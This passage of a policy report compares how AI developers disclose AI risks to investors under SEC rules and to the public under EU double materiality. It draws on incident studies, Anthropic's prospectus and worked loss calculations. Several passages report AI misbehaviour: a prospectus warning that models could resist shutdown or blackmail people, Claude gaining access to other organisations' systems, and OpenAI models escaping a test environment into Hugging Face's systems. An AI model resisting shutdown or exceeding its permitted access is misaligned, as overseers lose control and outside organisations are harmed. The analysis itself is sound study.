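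Overall, 845 incidents had a matching warning both before and after, 99 had one only afterwards, and 950 had none. (The other seven had a warning that the company later dropped.) The share with none differs greatly between kinds of harm:

| Kind of harm | Incidents | No matching warning | In earlier years | Since 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System failures, such as errors, unreliable performance and security flaws | 796 | 33% | 61% (2016–19) | 19% |
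| Discrimination or toxic content affecting groups or society | 203 | 60% | 85% (before 2024) | 3% |
| Damage to public information, democratic processes or the distribution of power | 169 | 98% | 99% (before 2024) | 96% |

Disclosure of the first two kinds improved a great deal after ChatGPT's release in late 2022. The third kind hardly changed.

One possible explanation is that companies mention only a few types of risk, and damage to society happens not to be among them. To test this, the researchers randomly shuffled the risk types among each company's incidents within a year, 1,000 times. By chance, about 29% of the incidents in the bottom row would have had a warning in force when they happened, but only 1% did. The gap also appears within individual companies. Alphabet had warned beforehand about the risk type in 66% of its system failures but in none of its incidents of damage to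 society. For Microsoft, the figures were 60% and none.

Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that companies report a harm in their filings when somebody can make them pay for it. Someone who suffers discrimination can complain or sue, but nobody in particular has a claim when public debate deteriorates. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers could see only the disclosures and not the costs, so they cannot rule out that some of the unreported harms also cost the companies money.

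Amazon and Apple do not fit the pattern as well. Amazon had a relevant warning in place for only 8 of 150 incidents and Apple for 12 of 72, even when their systems injured workers or failed users. This is probably because a single incident is tiny relative to the rest of their business. Tesla, which depends much more on its driver-assistance software, had a relevant warning in place for 93% of its incidents.

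Company warnings covered cyberattacks and weapons better than one might expect. These belong to a group of risk types in which only 30–42% of incidents lacked a matching company warning. But the sample underrepresents malicious uses of AI, which make up 43% of all 9,001 incidents and only 8% of the 1,901 in the sample, largely because the records often name no company.

### What happens to a warning after an incident

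The researchers compared the wording of warnings for the 845 incidents that had one both before and after. In 45% of cases the company left the passage unchanged, and in another 44% it changed the text without adding anything about the relevant risk. It referred to the incident's technology, product or harm in 2.7% of cases. Companies themselves reported 33 of the 1,901 incidents in the whole sample, or 1.7%, which is close to the 1.3% that Chincholikar and Chawla found with a different method.

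General warnings accompanied 91% of the incidents in Chincholikar and Chawla's study and about half in Allmendinger and colleagues'. The studies seem to disagree mostly because they matched warnings to incidents differently. Chincholikar and Chawla required only a shared technology, whereas Allmendinger and colleagues required the same type of risk. Allmendinger and colleagues' rule is still fairly generous. When they relaxed it to count a warning about any harm from AI, 26% of the incidents still had none.

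The warnings also differ in whose harm they describe. Of the 951 incidents with a matching warning before or after the incident, 525 had at least one passage that described harm to somebody outside the company. For 365, the passages described harm only to the company, through lawsuits, fines, lost revenue or a damaged reputation. Most of these 365 involved failures of the AI system, so a company can disclose that its model makes mistakes without mentioning the people who rely on its answers.

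The paper is a preprint and may not have been peer reviewed. Anthropic's Claude models did most of the labelling, and their labels closely matched those of a human who labelled 100 incidents and 100 passages from filings. A larger limitation is that the sample excludes private companies. The databases link OpenAI to more incidents than any SEC-registered company except Alphabet. Anthropic, which was private until November, also ranks high.

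### Two prospectuses under the same test

Anthropic published its S-1 on 26 October 2026. The risk section takes up 93 of its 335 pages (28%), according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. About 38 of the 277 pages in SpaceX's prospectus (14%) covered risk, and critics said the prospectus barely mentioned weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control.

In its filing, Anthropic wrote that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It warned that models could resist being shut down, or even blackmail people into keeping them running. It said models could also gain access to other organisations' systems against the user's intentions, and that such behaviour could have more severe consequences as models become more autonomous. It added that criminals could use the models to develop weapons or carry out cyberattacks.

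SEC Chairman Atkins called Anthropic's disclosure unusual. Its length alone is less unusual. Jay Ritter, a specialist in share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies going public commonly list a sprawling set of risks. The 93 pages of risks make up 28% of the document, but they also cover routine matters such as hackers stealing company data, so the catastrophic risks take up much less than that.

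Both companies had to meet the same legal standard, but several things could explain why their disclosures differed so much. AI is only one of SpaceX's businesses, and it also had to describe the dangers of rockets and satellites. Anthropic had been publishing accounts of its models' bad behaviour for years, and if it had told investors much less than it had told the public, shareholders could later have argued that the S-1 was a half-truth. SpaceX had published less that its filing needed to match. Warnings are also an easy way to reduce the risk of strict liability under Section 11, and companies' lawyers may differ over how much warning to include. The page counts are therefore a poor measure of how dangerous each company's models are.

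### General warnings and test results

CBS News reports only possibilities from the risk section, with no test scores, rates of misbehaviour or capability thresholds that a model has reached. Anthropic had specific findings available, such as the raised risk rating in its September system card. SpaceX's prospectus barely mentions weapons or cyberattacks, so it is unlikely to contain test results about them.

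The warning about access to other organisations' systems is the most delicate, because Claude had already gained such access at three organisations by October. If Anthropic wrote only that this could happen, its wording would resemble Alphabet's after the Google+ flaw. But unlike Alphabet, Anthropic had disclosed the incidents itself, in July, so a shareholder would have trouble showing that the company hid anything.

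There is a reasonable case for leaving test results out of a prospectus. The risk-factor rule requires companies to disclose risks, but not the evidence behind them. Anthropic released a new model in September, another three weeks later and two more in November, so any figures in the S-1 would soon have been out of date. Investors who want test results can read the system cards.

Section 11 covers the S-1, whereas a claim over a system card would probably fall under Rule 10b-5, a standard that is harder for plaintiffs to meet. The general warnings are therefore in the document with stricter liability, and the specific findings are in one where a careless omission carries less legal risk for the company. A prospectus could avoid most of the problem with outdated figures by stating the latest risk rating and the date of the test.

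### Did Anthropic play down the danger?

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI in his newsletter, thezvi, thought Anthropic had said too little in the same filing. He complained that the filing mentioned existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and treated alignment problems mostly as ordinary ones. In his view, Anthropic wanted to claim a grand mission while sounding as much like a normal company as possible, and it played down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

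CBS News had a very different impression of Anthropic's prospectus than Mowshowitz did, but the two can be reconciled. "Catastrophic or existential risks" is a startling phrase in a securities filing, and Anthropic disclosed a lot compared with other prospectuses. But the subject takes up only a small part of the document, and a reader who thinks AI might kill everyone would expect it to dominate. Given how dangerous Mowshowitz estimates AI to be, Anthropic disclosed very little.

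According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic claims in the filing that it will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve recursive self-improvement, which means using AI to build better AI. CBS News reports that the company also warned that, if it succeeds, flaws could pass from one model to the next and be "difficult to detect or remediate", and new models could arrive too quickly for it to evaluate them. Both failure and success are risks for shareholders, but success is the greater worry for everyone else.

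Anthropic told investors that a catastrophic AI incident might cause more harm than any single insurer, or possibly the whole insurance industry, could cover. It had a financial reason to disclose this, since it would have to pay uninsured claims itself. But the disclosure also gives the public a rough idea of how much damage Anthropic thinks is possible, more plainly than a list of dangers would.

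Beyond a certain point, though, investors have no financial reason to care how large the damage is. Mowshowitz compared Anthropic's shares with its bonds and joked that the company might also kill everyone, "but in that case the stock and the bond perform identically".

### The first double materiality assessments

The best evidence on how European companies apply the double test comes from *Double Materiality in Practice*, a University of Hamburg working paper by Nahrstedt. He drew a random sample of 350 listed EU companies with more than 500 employees, leaving out Swedish companies because Sweden had delayed the CSRD by a year. Of these, 241 had published a sustainability report for 2024 that claimed to follow the CSRD, and he could compare 202 of those reports with the same companies' reports for 2025.

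For each of the ten ESRS topics, he recorded whether the company considered the topic material. Where the report was clear enough, he also recorded whether the reason was a positive impact, a negative impact, a financial risk or an opportunity. Nearly every company found climate change and its own workforce material (99.6% for each). Consumers and end-users, the topic that best fits harm to people who use an AI product, was material for 70.5% of companies. Affected communities, which might cover outsiders, had the lowest rate, at 37.9%.

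The rates vary by industry in a way that probably reflects how the topics are defined. About 82% of utilities found affected communities material, presumably because they build power stations and use land. Only five of the 23 information technology companies (21.7%) did. Fifteen of the 23 found consumers material, slightly below the average for all industries. With so few companies, these figures are only indicative, but they support the suspicion that the standard on communities suits mines and plants better than software. A technology company may have found the topic immaterial simply because it owns little land.

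A company can find a topic material without reporting a harm. On consumers and most other social topics, companies were more likely to report a material positive impact than a negative one. A software company, for example, could list consumers as a material topic because its products save them time.

The comparison between the two years gives some evidence that the impact test affects what companies report. In 2025, companies dropped financial risks and opportunities under almost every topic. The number of negative impacts they reported remained stable overall, which was enough to keep many topics in the reports. The main exceptions were pollution and affected communities, where companies reported fewer negative impacts. Nahrstedt cannot tell whether companies were learning to be more selective, copying their competitors or anticipating the EU's cuts.

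The reports are also hard to read. They averaged 114 pages in 2025, and the English versions scored about 21 on an index meant to estimate the years of formal education a reader needs.

### AI in European sustainability reports

AI is not one of the ten topics, so Nahrstedt's figures cannot show how often companies mention it. A company that reported on data protection and one that reported on a chatbot's advice to children would both be counted as finding consumers material. An entity-specific disclosure about AI, which the rules allow, would not appear in the figures.

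*Artificial Intelligence as an Emerging Risk Dimension in Corporate Sustainability Reporting* (2026), a study by researchers at the University of Maribor in Slovenia, analysed the content of 20 sustainability reports from companies in digitally intensive industries. References to AI risks were increasingly common, but they often lacked depth and did not follow a common format. Companies said too little about the effects of algorithmic decisions on human rights, such as discrimination, and disclosed little about how they governed AI internally.

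These findings resemble those from American filings, which is a little disappointing for supporters of double materiality. Companies that had to consider their effects on people still tended to write about AI in general terms. But 20 reports are a small sample, and the researchers chose a few cases for close reading, not to represent all companies. They submitted the paper in January 2026, so the reports can hardly reflect more than the first year of the new rules. Early climate reporting was also vague, but became more precise as companies and standard-setters agreed on what to measure.

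There does not appear to be a reliable large-sample figure for how often European companies report AI's effects on the public. The closest count comes from American filings written for investors, in which some passage named a victim outside the company for 525 incidents. This does not show that the investor test is better at bringing out harm to the public, because researchers had lists of incidents to compare with the American filings, and nobody seems to have done the same with European reports yet. Allmendinger and colleagues propose this as a next step, to see whether the damage to society that is missing from SEC filings is reported under the impact test.

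For frontier developers, there is almost nothing to compare. Nahrstedt sampled only listed companies with headquarters in the EU, which excludes OpenAI, Anthropic, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and SpaceX. The first reports on whole non-EU groups are not due until 2029. Until then, poor reporting on AI in European reports is mostly evidence about companies that use other people's models. Such companies may honestly judge that AI is a minor part of their impact, and they would have no dangerous-capability test results to report.

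## Whether serving investors also brings out risks to the public

Until the first EU reports on non-EU groups appear, the official filings US developers must make are mainly for investors. Many people think this is good enough, even though the investor test does not count harm to outsiders for its own sake. They expect the test to reveal most of that harm anyway, because a company that injures the public usually ends up paying for it.

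### How harm is supposed to reach investors

The argument is that harm to the public costs a company money through lawsuits, regulation and lost trust, and investors care about whatever costs the company money. A test based on investors' interests would therefore make the company disclose the danger, even though the test wasn't designed to protect the public.

In *Corporate Reporting*, Ann Lipton (2022), a law professor at the University of Colorado, describes the wider theory behind this without defending it. In this theory, US corporations are supposed to serve shareholders, who are presumed to care only about profit, and the main protection for everyone else is to make harmful conduct unprofitable. Regulators fine companies that break the law, consumers avoid harmful products, and employees leave for better-behaved competitors. These costs eventually lead companies to give up harmful business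 in search of higher profits.

For some AI risks the theory is convincing. Suppose a chatbot sold to schools starts giving children dangerous advice, and within months parents sue, school districts cancel their contracts and a regulator opens an inquiry. An investor would want to know about the problem for purely financial reasons, and a warning written for investors would also help the parents.

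### An AI incident item for investors

Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025), in *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, turned this way of thinking into a detailed plan. They work at the Social Science Research Council, and their proposed 8-K item for AI incidents is part of a larger package modelled on the SEC's 2023 cybersecurity rule. That rule combines the four-day 8-K with an annual account, in the 10-K, of how the company manages cyber risk. They believe that, with strong enforcement, it has made companies' reports of cyber incidents much more timely and easier to compare. For AI they propose that:

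- the SEC issue guidance on which AI incidents are material, such as systemic model failures, major outages and significant changes to safety guardrails;
- companies file an 8-K when, for example, a model misprices loans, an error obliges them to put things right for many customers, or they suddenly lose access to an outside model they depend on;
- every 10-K describe who oversees AI at the company, how it tests and monitors its systems, and which suppliers it relies on;
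- large private companies lose the exemptions that keep them out of the reporting system.

The last proposal concerns the JOBS Act of 2012, which raised from 500 to 2,000 the number of shareholders at which a company must register. Employees paid in shares do not count, and a vehicle that pools money from many investors counts as one shareholder. When Strauss and his colleagues were writing, these rules meant that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had to register, though Anthropic has since chosen to list.

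The plan's most distinctive feature is that a company would have to file an 8-K because of a meaningful effect on its business, not because its model had changed or gained a new ability. The plan treats capability thresholds as arbitrary and abstract, whereas investors, courts and boards already know how to judge an effect on a business. Once companies publish these effects, auditors, insurers and researchers can use the information, and well-run companies should be able to raise money more cheaply. The plan also has a political advantage because it relies on the principle that SEC Chairman Atkins says he wants to restore.

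Strauss and O'Reilly (2025) went further in a shorter article, *AI Isn't a Superintelligence. It's a Market in Need of Disclosure*. They contrasted two stories about AI risk, one about a runaway superintelligence and one about companies competing for profit, and wrote that "only one belongs in corporate filings", meaning the second. Their example was social media, which began as a way to connect friends and became a way to hold people's attention once companies had to make money from it.

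The proposal's argument about capabilities has some merit, because a test score is weak evidence of what will happen outside the test, and a company could fill pages with scores that no reader knows how to interpret. Under the proposal, a sharp change in a safety measurement could still prompt a company to consider filing.

But the choice between the two stories looks less clear than it did in October 2025. Nine months later, OpenAI's models got out of a test environment and into Hugging Face's systems. Competition may well have contributed by hurrying the developers, but the models also did something nobody asked them to do. Under the plan, the break-in would lead to an 8-K only if it meaningfully affected OpenAI's own business. So the plan depends heavily on how much a company is itself hurt by the harm it causes others.

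### The part of the harm that comes back

A company can lose no more than it owns. If it owes victims more than that, it goes bankrupt and the victims don't receive the rest, because limited liability protects the shareholders' other property. Lawyers call a company in this position "judgment-proof". Insurance doesn't remove the limit, and Anthropic told investors that a catastrophe might exceed what insurers could cover.

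Even far below that limit, the law leaves victims to bear much of the harm themselves. If a criminal uses a model to attack a hospital, patients who want compensation from the developer have to find out which model he used, show that its developer was at fault, and persuade a court that the developer should answer for what the criminal did. Other harms are spread across so many people that nobody has much reason to sue. A million people who each lose $50 worth of time have lost $50 million between them, but few of them will hire a lawyer. State governments can sue on behalf of many people at once, as they did against Meta, but these suits take years and states can't bring one for every harm.

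Regulation and lost trust also cost a developer money, perhaps more than lawsuits would. After a serious accident, a government might take the model off the market, or customers might leave for a rival. The developer's loss depends partly on whether customers have an alternative. If they lost confidence in every developer, the one responsible might still suffer severe losses, but some of the cost would fall on its competitors' shareholders.

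### A trillion-dollar harm in numbers

Suppose a developer believes its model has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing a disaster that costs the public $1 trillion, and a test result then persuades it that the chance is 1 in 1,000. The finding raises the expected harm by $900 million a year, from $100 million to $1 billion.

Suppose also that a tenth of any harm reaches the company through lawsuits, fines and lost business. The table compares a developer worth $1.5 trillion with one worth $20 billion. (All the figures are invented.)

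| | Worth $1.5 trillion | Worth $20 billion |
|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the harm | $100 billion | $100 billion |
| What the company would actually lose | $100 billion | $20 billion, which is all it has |
| Rise in its expected loss per year | $90 million | $18 million |
| The same, as a share of its value | 0.006% | 0.09% |
| The same, as a share of the rise in expected public harm | 10% | 2% |

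The smaller company has more reason to care in proportion to its size, but its loss reflects less of the danger. If the disaster cost the public $10 trillion instead of $1 trillion, the $18 million would not change.

If the extra danger were permanent and investors discounted future losses at 10% a year, the finding would reduce the larger company's value by about 0.06% and the smaller one's by about 0.9%. Most investors would not consider either percentage important, since share prices often move that much in a day for no clear reason.

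The assumption that a company bears a tenth of the harm is a guess. But even if the larger company bore the whole trillion dollars, its expected loss would rise by only 0.06% of its value each year, because the disaster is unlikely and the company is huge. With the original tenth, the disaster would cost the larger company 6.7% of its value even if it were certain to happen.

This arithmetic isn't the legal test. Under *Basic*, courts weigh probability against magnitude rather than multiply them, and the SEC staff's guidance warns against relying on percentages. An investor might reasonably worry about a tenfold rise in the chance of ruin, especially if most of her savings were in the smaller company. The finding might also be material because it contradicted something the company had told investors. But then the contradiction would make it material, not the size of the harm to the public.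 A finding about a danger a hundred times smaller could be just as material if it contradicted the same statement.

### When the company is very large

Materiality is relative to the company, so the bar rises as the company grows. In *Too Big to Disclose* (Georgiev, 2017), law professor George Georgiev studies companies so large that hardly anything is material to them, and he calls the resulting gaps in disclosure "materiality blindspots".

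His best-known example is Microsoft's 2011 purchase of Skype for $8.5 billion, which was the largest deal in Microsoft's 36-year history and equal to 7.8% of its assets. Companies must file their material acquisition agreements, but Microsoft filed neither the agreement nor a summary of its terms, presumably because it judged the agreement immaterial. Georgiev also found that Microsoft had filed none of the agreements for the 76 private companies it bought between September 2006 and August 2016. For 72 of those deals, its SEC filings did not give the price.

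Microsoft announced the Skype deal in a press release, so investors knew about it. Matters that a company never mentions are harder to find, but Georgiev was able to compare the reports of Berkshire Hathaway, the conglomerate that Warren Buffett ran, with those of its railway, BNSF. BNSF still filed its own reports with the SEC because it had issued bonds before Berkshire bought it. Between 2011 and 2015, its reports described an antitrust lawsuit, tax disputes and claims over asbestos, injuries and pollution. At the end of 2015 it put its likely losses at $330–445 million for the injury and asbestos claims and at $285–500 million for the environmental ones. Berkshire's own reports for the same years mentioned no individual legal proceedings. SEC rules do not require a company to report a claim for damages worth less than 10% of its assets, a threshold of about $55 billion for Berkshire.

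Nobody can run the same comparison on Google DeepMind, because it doesn't file its own reports with the SEC. If it did, those reports would presumably describe dangers that Alphabet's 10-K leaves out. Investors have one argument against such omissions. In a 2011 case, investors complained that the investment firm Blackstone had left known trends out of its registration statement. A federal appeals court let the claim proceed, holding that an omission can be material if it matters to a particularly important part of the business, even if it is small for the company as a whole. Alphabet's managers have told investors a great deal about AI's importance, so a court might apply the same reasoning to them. However, Georgiev thinks the exception is very narrow, and it does not itself create a duty to disclose.

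Georgiev proposes that the SEC add fixed dollar amounts to some of its rules, so that a matter above a certain size must be disclosed however large the company is. This would fix only part of the problem in the example above. A threshold of $50 million in expected losses would require disclosure from the larger developer, whose loss rises by $90 million, but not from the smaller one, whose loss rises by $18 million, even though the public faces the same danger from both. To treat them alike, the rule would have to count the harm to the public, and then it would no longer be a test of what matters to investors. Georgiev wrote mainly about contracts, lawsuits and spending, and did not take a position on whether companies should have to report on social and environmental matters.

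### An outcome with no share price

The investor test has a different problem with human extinction, the worst outcome some AI researchers fear. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing everyone within the decade above 10%, according to State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026). He thought the risk from current models was low but worried about later ones.

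An investor who put the chance of human extinction from AI above one in ten would expect to lose more than a tenth of the value of her Anthropic shares. But she would expect to lose the same proportion on her supermarket shares, government bonds and house, so her estimate gives her no reason to prefer one investment to another. Nor could anyone make money by betting on extinction, because nobody would be left to pay or collect. Her only sensible financial response would be to save less and spend more now. We can therefore learn little about this risk from market prices, because people who buy the shares are paying for what they will be worth if humanity survives.

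Before the prospectus came out, the article described a warning about human extinction as "either the most material risk factor ever filed or a category error", and predicted that Anthropic would discuss catastrophe as a matter of regulation, reputation and liability. The prediction was roughly half right, since Anthropic connected the danger to those business risks but also referred openly to existential risks to humanity. Around the same time, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) published a parody of the risk section, in which the company starts to explain how to value its shares by their "terminal value", a standard term in finance, and then reconsiders the word.

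Shareholders vote as well as trade, and the Supreme Court first defined materiality in a case about a vote. A shareholder choosing directors would surely want to know whether the company's own staff thought its next model might kill her, and it would be strange to call that unreasonable. Under Atkins's reading, the information would still have to help her evaluate her financial return, and it does so here only because she would earn no return if the model killed her.

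### Owners of the whole market

The discussion so far has assumed an investor who owns shares in one company. Most large investors own shares in hundreds or thousands, often through index funds, which hold shares across the whole market. If a developer's model damages hospitals, banks and airlines, these investors lose money on those companies too. Their interests may therefore be closer to the public's than they appeared in the earlier calculation.

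*Systematic Stewardship* (Gordon, 2022) argues that investors can protect themselves against one company's bad luck by owning many companies, but not against something that hurts the whole economy. Someone who owns both Burger King and McDonald's gains little if Burger King improves its restaurants, because it will mostly take customers from McDonald's. But in the financial crisis of 2007–09, the failure of a single bank, Lehman Brothers, hurt companies of every kind. Gordon concludes that index funds should focus less on improving individual companies and more on reducing dangers to the whole economy, such as climate change, financial instability and, more tentatively, social instability. By the same logic, a severe AI disaster would belong on the list, and human extinction would be the clearest case.

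Investors have already applied this reasoning to climate change. Karamally (2026), writing for the Center for Climate and Energy Solutions, describes managing climate risk as a fiduciary duty that long-term diversified investors owe to the people whose money they manage. *Externalities and the Common Owner* (Condon, 2019) argues that diversified shareholders may even have reason to steer a company away from maximising its own profit. In one of its examples, which Gordon discusses, shareholders force ExxonMobil to cut its oil production drastically. The company's value falls sharply, but a diversified owner gains overall because the rest of her portfolio suffers less from climate change.

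One objection, which Gordon credits to Marcel Kahan and Edward Rock, is that other oil producers might fill the gap. An AI developer that held back a model could face the same problem with its rivals. The objection is much weaker against disclosure, since publishing a test result doesn't require anyone to sell less. Disclosure may even help competitors, because if one developer reports that a certain kind of test environment leaks, others can check theirs. Companies count information that helps a rival as a cost, but Georgiev (2026), in *Disclosure as a Corporate Governance Tool*, notes that it is largely a transfer from one company to another, and shareholders who own both companies are on both sides of it. These shareholders have reason to want more disclosure than any single company would choose.

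Suppose that 10% of the harm falls on the $1.5 trillion developer, as before, that another 30% falls on other listed companies, and that the whole stock market is worth $60 trillion. Investors who own the whole market now bear 40% of the harm instead of 10%, a considerable improvement, and their expected loss rises by $360 million a year. That increase is 0.0006% of the market's value, a smaller share than the developer's own shareholders lost. It would cost a saver with $100,000 in an index fund 60 cents a year.

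A disclosure can be well worth making without being important to an investor. Publishing the finding might cost the developer a few hundred thousand dollars, which would be well worth it if it reduced the danger even slightly, but it is hard to argue that a reasonable investor would consider 60 cents important. The best hope for this approach is the manager of an index fund, who could act for millions of savers at once but would need to get the information first.

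### What diversified owners leave out

Gordon acknowledges that people have interests their portfolios do not capture, and that share ownership is concentrated among the wealthy, so a fund won't take full account of harm to people who own few or no shares. Gordon also notes that much of the economy, including OpenAI, is privately held, and that governments will not give their powers to fund managers. In the example, 60% of the harm still falls outside the stock market. A death would affect the portfolio only through the loss of that person's work and spending.

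Diversified owners also profit from AI. Strauss and colleagues attribute 80% of the stock market's gains in 2025, up to October, to AI companies. If publishing an alarming finding led to restrictions that took 0.1% off the value of a $60 trillion market, its owners would lose $60 billion. That is more than 160 times the $360 million a year that the danger costs them, so a purely financial owner might prefer not to hear about the danger. Someone who is neither an investor nor an AI user would weigh the danger against the market loss differently.

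Diversification can even make investors less concerned about whether a single developer survives. Gordon notes that diversified shareholders push managers to take greater business risks because they can absorb the failure of any one company. This is sensible when the failure hurts only the company, but a developer can fail in ways that hurt everyone else.

Fund managers also have reasons to keep quiet. Kahan and Rock (2023), in *Systemic Stewardship with Tradeoffs*, expect investors who own the whole market to act alone and claim to be improving the company itself, not to act together or openly ask one company to sacrifice its value for the others. This rules out much useful action, at least where a company's interests really conflict with those of the rest of the market. Gordon (2023) replied that courts already let directors run a company in ways that suit a controlling shareholder, and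 asked why they shouldn't be able to accommodate diversified shareholders too. Even so, he had recommended that funds mostly react to other shareholders' proposals instead of making their own. The SEC's plan to rescind Rule 14a-8 would remove the federal route by which many of those proposals reach a vote.

Rose (2024), in *A Hard Look at Portfolio-Focused Stewardship*, accepts that diversified investors want to maximise the value of their whole portfolio, but doubts that they would gain overall from having fund managers press individual companies to act for the benefit of the others. Managers have their own interests, information is imperfect and markets change. She also raises a legal worry about disclosure rules meant to help investors price dangers to the whole economy. Such dangers are hard to establish, and the SEC's powers could expand greatly if courts readily deferred to its view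 of what counts as one. Supporters of an AI disclosure rule would struggle to answer this, because nobody can yet show how likely an AI catastrophe is, or even that the chance is large enough to matter to the economy.

### Harm that becomes a cost later

The other common reply is that a harm that costs a company nothing today may be expensive in ten years, as laws and public opinion change in response to it. The EU standards contain a similar point about impacts that later become financial. On this view, long-term investors will want to know about public harm early, and the two tests gradually converge.

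Harm to the public sometimes becomes material to investors. Meta's $17 billion settlement came about five years after Frances Haugen's documents on Instagram became public, so harm to teenagers eventually cost shareholders a lot of money. But this did not help teenagers who used Instagram throughout those five years. People need to know about a danger while they can still avoid it, and by the time a harm is expensive enough to be material to investors, most of it may have happened.

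The argument also has a circularity. A harm usually leads to lawsuits and regulation because somebody finds out about it. When Google's staff considered whether to reveal the Google+ flaw, they expected that doing so would bring regulators in. A company that thinks nobody will find out can expect the harm to cost it little, conclude that the information is not material, and withhold it. The secrecy then helps make that conclusion correct. Leaks, whistleblowers and court orders weaken this effect, and a careful company will allow for them. But they are least likely for something like an unreleased model's test results, which only a few employees may have seen.

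Some harms may never become a cost to the company, such as damage to public debate, which companies' filings hardly ever mentioned. A sudden catastrophe differs because its costs come all at once, so investors have no time to watch them rise.

Anthropic's S-1 shows that an investor document can describe dangers to humanity, at least when the company already talks about them in public. When a company doesn't, its disclosure is probably closer to what was found for 307 incidents, of which companies described four specifically. Georgiev (2026) adds that many decisions companies present as judgements of materiality actually weigh the cost of disclosing something against the risk of being sued for leaving it out. People outside the company who face the danger usually can't bring that kind of suit.

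### Disclosure designed for the public

Lipton (2019) argues in *Not Everything is About Investors* that the public should not have to depend on disclosure meant for investors. She notes that many US laws require companies to publish specific information, but only the securities laws require them to give a general account of themselves. Anyone can read securities filings, so regulators, competitors, employees and local communities have long used them to find out what companies are doing, even though the filings are written for investors.

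In the Progressive Era of the early twentieth century and again in the 1970s, reformers proposed that corporations report to society in general. Both times, the result was disclosure to investors, who were expected to stand in for everyone else. Lipton thinks this compromise is "no longer tenable" for two reasons. Companies can now grow enormous without ever filing public reports, because Congress and the SEC have made it much easier to raise money privately. And investors use their better information to push managers to act in ways that benefit investors and harm consumers and workers.

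Both reasons apply to AI developers. OpenAI is the most obvious example of a large company that does not yet file public reports, and its private investors may well know things about its models that its users do not. Lipton and Strauss and colleagues agree that large private companies should not escape reporting, but they disagree about whom the reports are for. Strauss and colleagues would bring OpenAI into the existing system and let the public read reports written for investors. Lipton would have the law recognise the public as an audience and base disclosure on its needs.

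US law occasionally requires companies to include information in their SEC filings even if they judge it immaterial. Under the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, companies have to report their use of minerals that may finance armed conflict, and mine operators have to report safety violations. Georgiev (2017) cites these as examples of information that lawmakers thought important as a matter of policy, often for reasons unrelated to investors. In later work, he argues that informing investors, changing companies' behaviour and informing society are compatible aims, and that information can be useful to investors even when other people want it too.

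Lipton's proposal faces serious objections. Like the EU's double test, it would have several audiences, and every interest group could answer "What should the public know?" with another item to disclose. Lipton could reply that the question gets much narrower when it concerns a particular danger, such as whether a model can help people make weapons.

The cost would also be easier to measure than the benefit, because companies can tell a regulator what a report costs them, but nobody can say what it is worth to know about a disaster that may never happen. Georgiev thinks this bias already works against disclosure for investors, and it would probably be worse for disclosure to the public. American companies could also challenge a new rule as compelled speech under the First Amendment. Georgiev expects courts to uphold rules that make companies describe how an issue affects their own business,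 since such statements are factual and uncontroversial. A developer would have a somewhat better case against having to describe the dangers its products pose to other people, although the results of its own tests are clearly factual.

A disclosure rule to protect the public would also need someone to enforce it. People who haven't bought or sold a company's shares can't sue under Rule 10b-5, even if a false statement harmed them, so lawmakers would have to authorize a regulator, the states or the victims themselves to enforce the new rule. The investor system has built up auditors, specialist lawyers and case law since the 1930s. A new system would lack most of these at first, which is probably the best practical reason to start with the existing one.

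## Dangerous-capability findings under the two tests

Disclosure rules designed for investors are less suited to weapons findings than to most others, because the possible harm is enormous and nearly all of it would fall on people who own no shares in the company. Suppose a developer runs a trial with volunteers who have only basic scientific training. Half use its new model to plan a mass-casualty weapon, and half use an ordinary search engine. Specialists grade the first group's plans clearly higher, and the developer concludes that the model gives meaningful help towards such a weapon.

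To compare the two tests, assume that the developer is listed in the US and also has to apply the full EU double test. It expects revenue of $12 billion next year, half of it from the new model. (The company, its trial and its figures are invented.)

### What an investor would want to know

If the developer postpones the release by two months to build safeguards, it loses about $1 billion, or 8% of the year's expected revenue. Most investors would consider that important, and if managers had promised a January launch, not disclosing the delay could make that promise a half-truth. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a similar delay, in which the company held up parts of the development and release of GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, for several weeks while it strengthened protections against cyberattacks.

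Safeguards can also reduce sales after release, because they block some innocent customers. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, while still barring work in fields such as virology and toxicology. *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that most cybersecurity tasks given to Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, go to an older model, and that organisations can apply to a verification programme if the safeguards hinder their biological research. If biologists bring in 3% of the invented developer's revenue and a quarter of them leave, it loses $90 million, which is less than 1% of its revenue.

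A government might also restrict the model, and the cost of that is much harder to predict. The attack itself adds little to the calculation, because even a disaster barely changes a large company's expected losses if it is very unlikely.

The finding could even raise the company's value, because a model that can guide a novice through dangerous biology can probably also help with useful biology, which drug companies will pay for. On 22 September, Anthropic published a system card that treats Opus 5.5 as able to help make known chemical or biological weapons. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), published the same day, called it "the new leading model" and described its performance before its safety. We can't tell how the stock market would have weighed the two documents, because Anthropic had not yet listed. We can't tell from Astra either, since OpenAI is still private.

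Good news can be as material as bad news. If the developer loses $1 billion to the delay and gains $1 billion in contracts with drug companies, its revenue forecast doesn't change, but it probably shouldn't treat these events as unimportant. SEC staff reasoned similarly that two accounting errors that cancel out can still mislead. A 10-K that promoted the contracts but left out how the same skills had helped the volunteers might also be a half-truth.

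In each case the developer would disclose because of a delay, a contract or an earlier promise. Another developer with none of these could get the same trial result and have nothing to report to investors. The number of people the weapon could kill has little effect on whether the result must be disclosed to them.

### Two assessors, opposite answers

Under impact materiality, severity is easy to judge because thousands of people could die, and death is both the gravest harm and irreversible. The current standard, reproduced in EFRAG's *ESRS 1* (2026), doesn't require a company to analyse scale, scope and irremediability separately if it can already conclude that an impact is severe.

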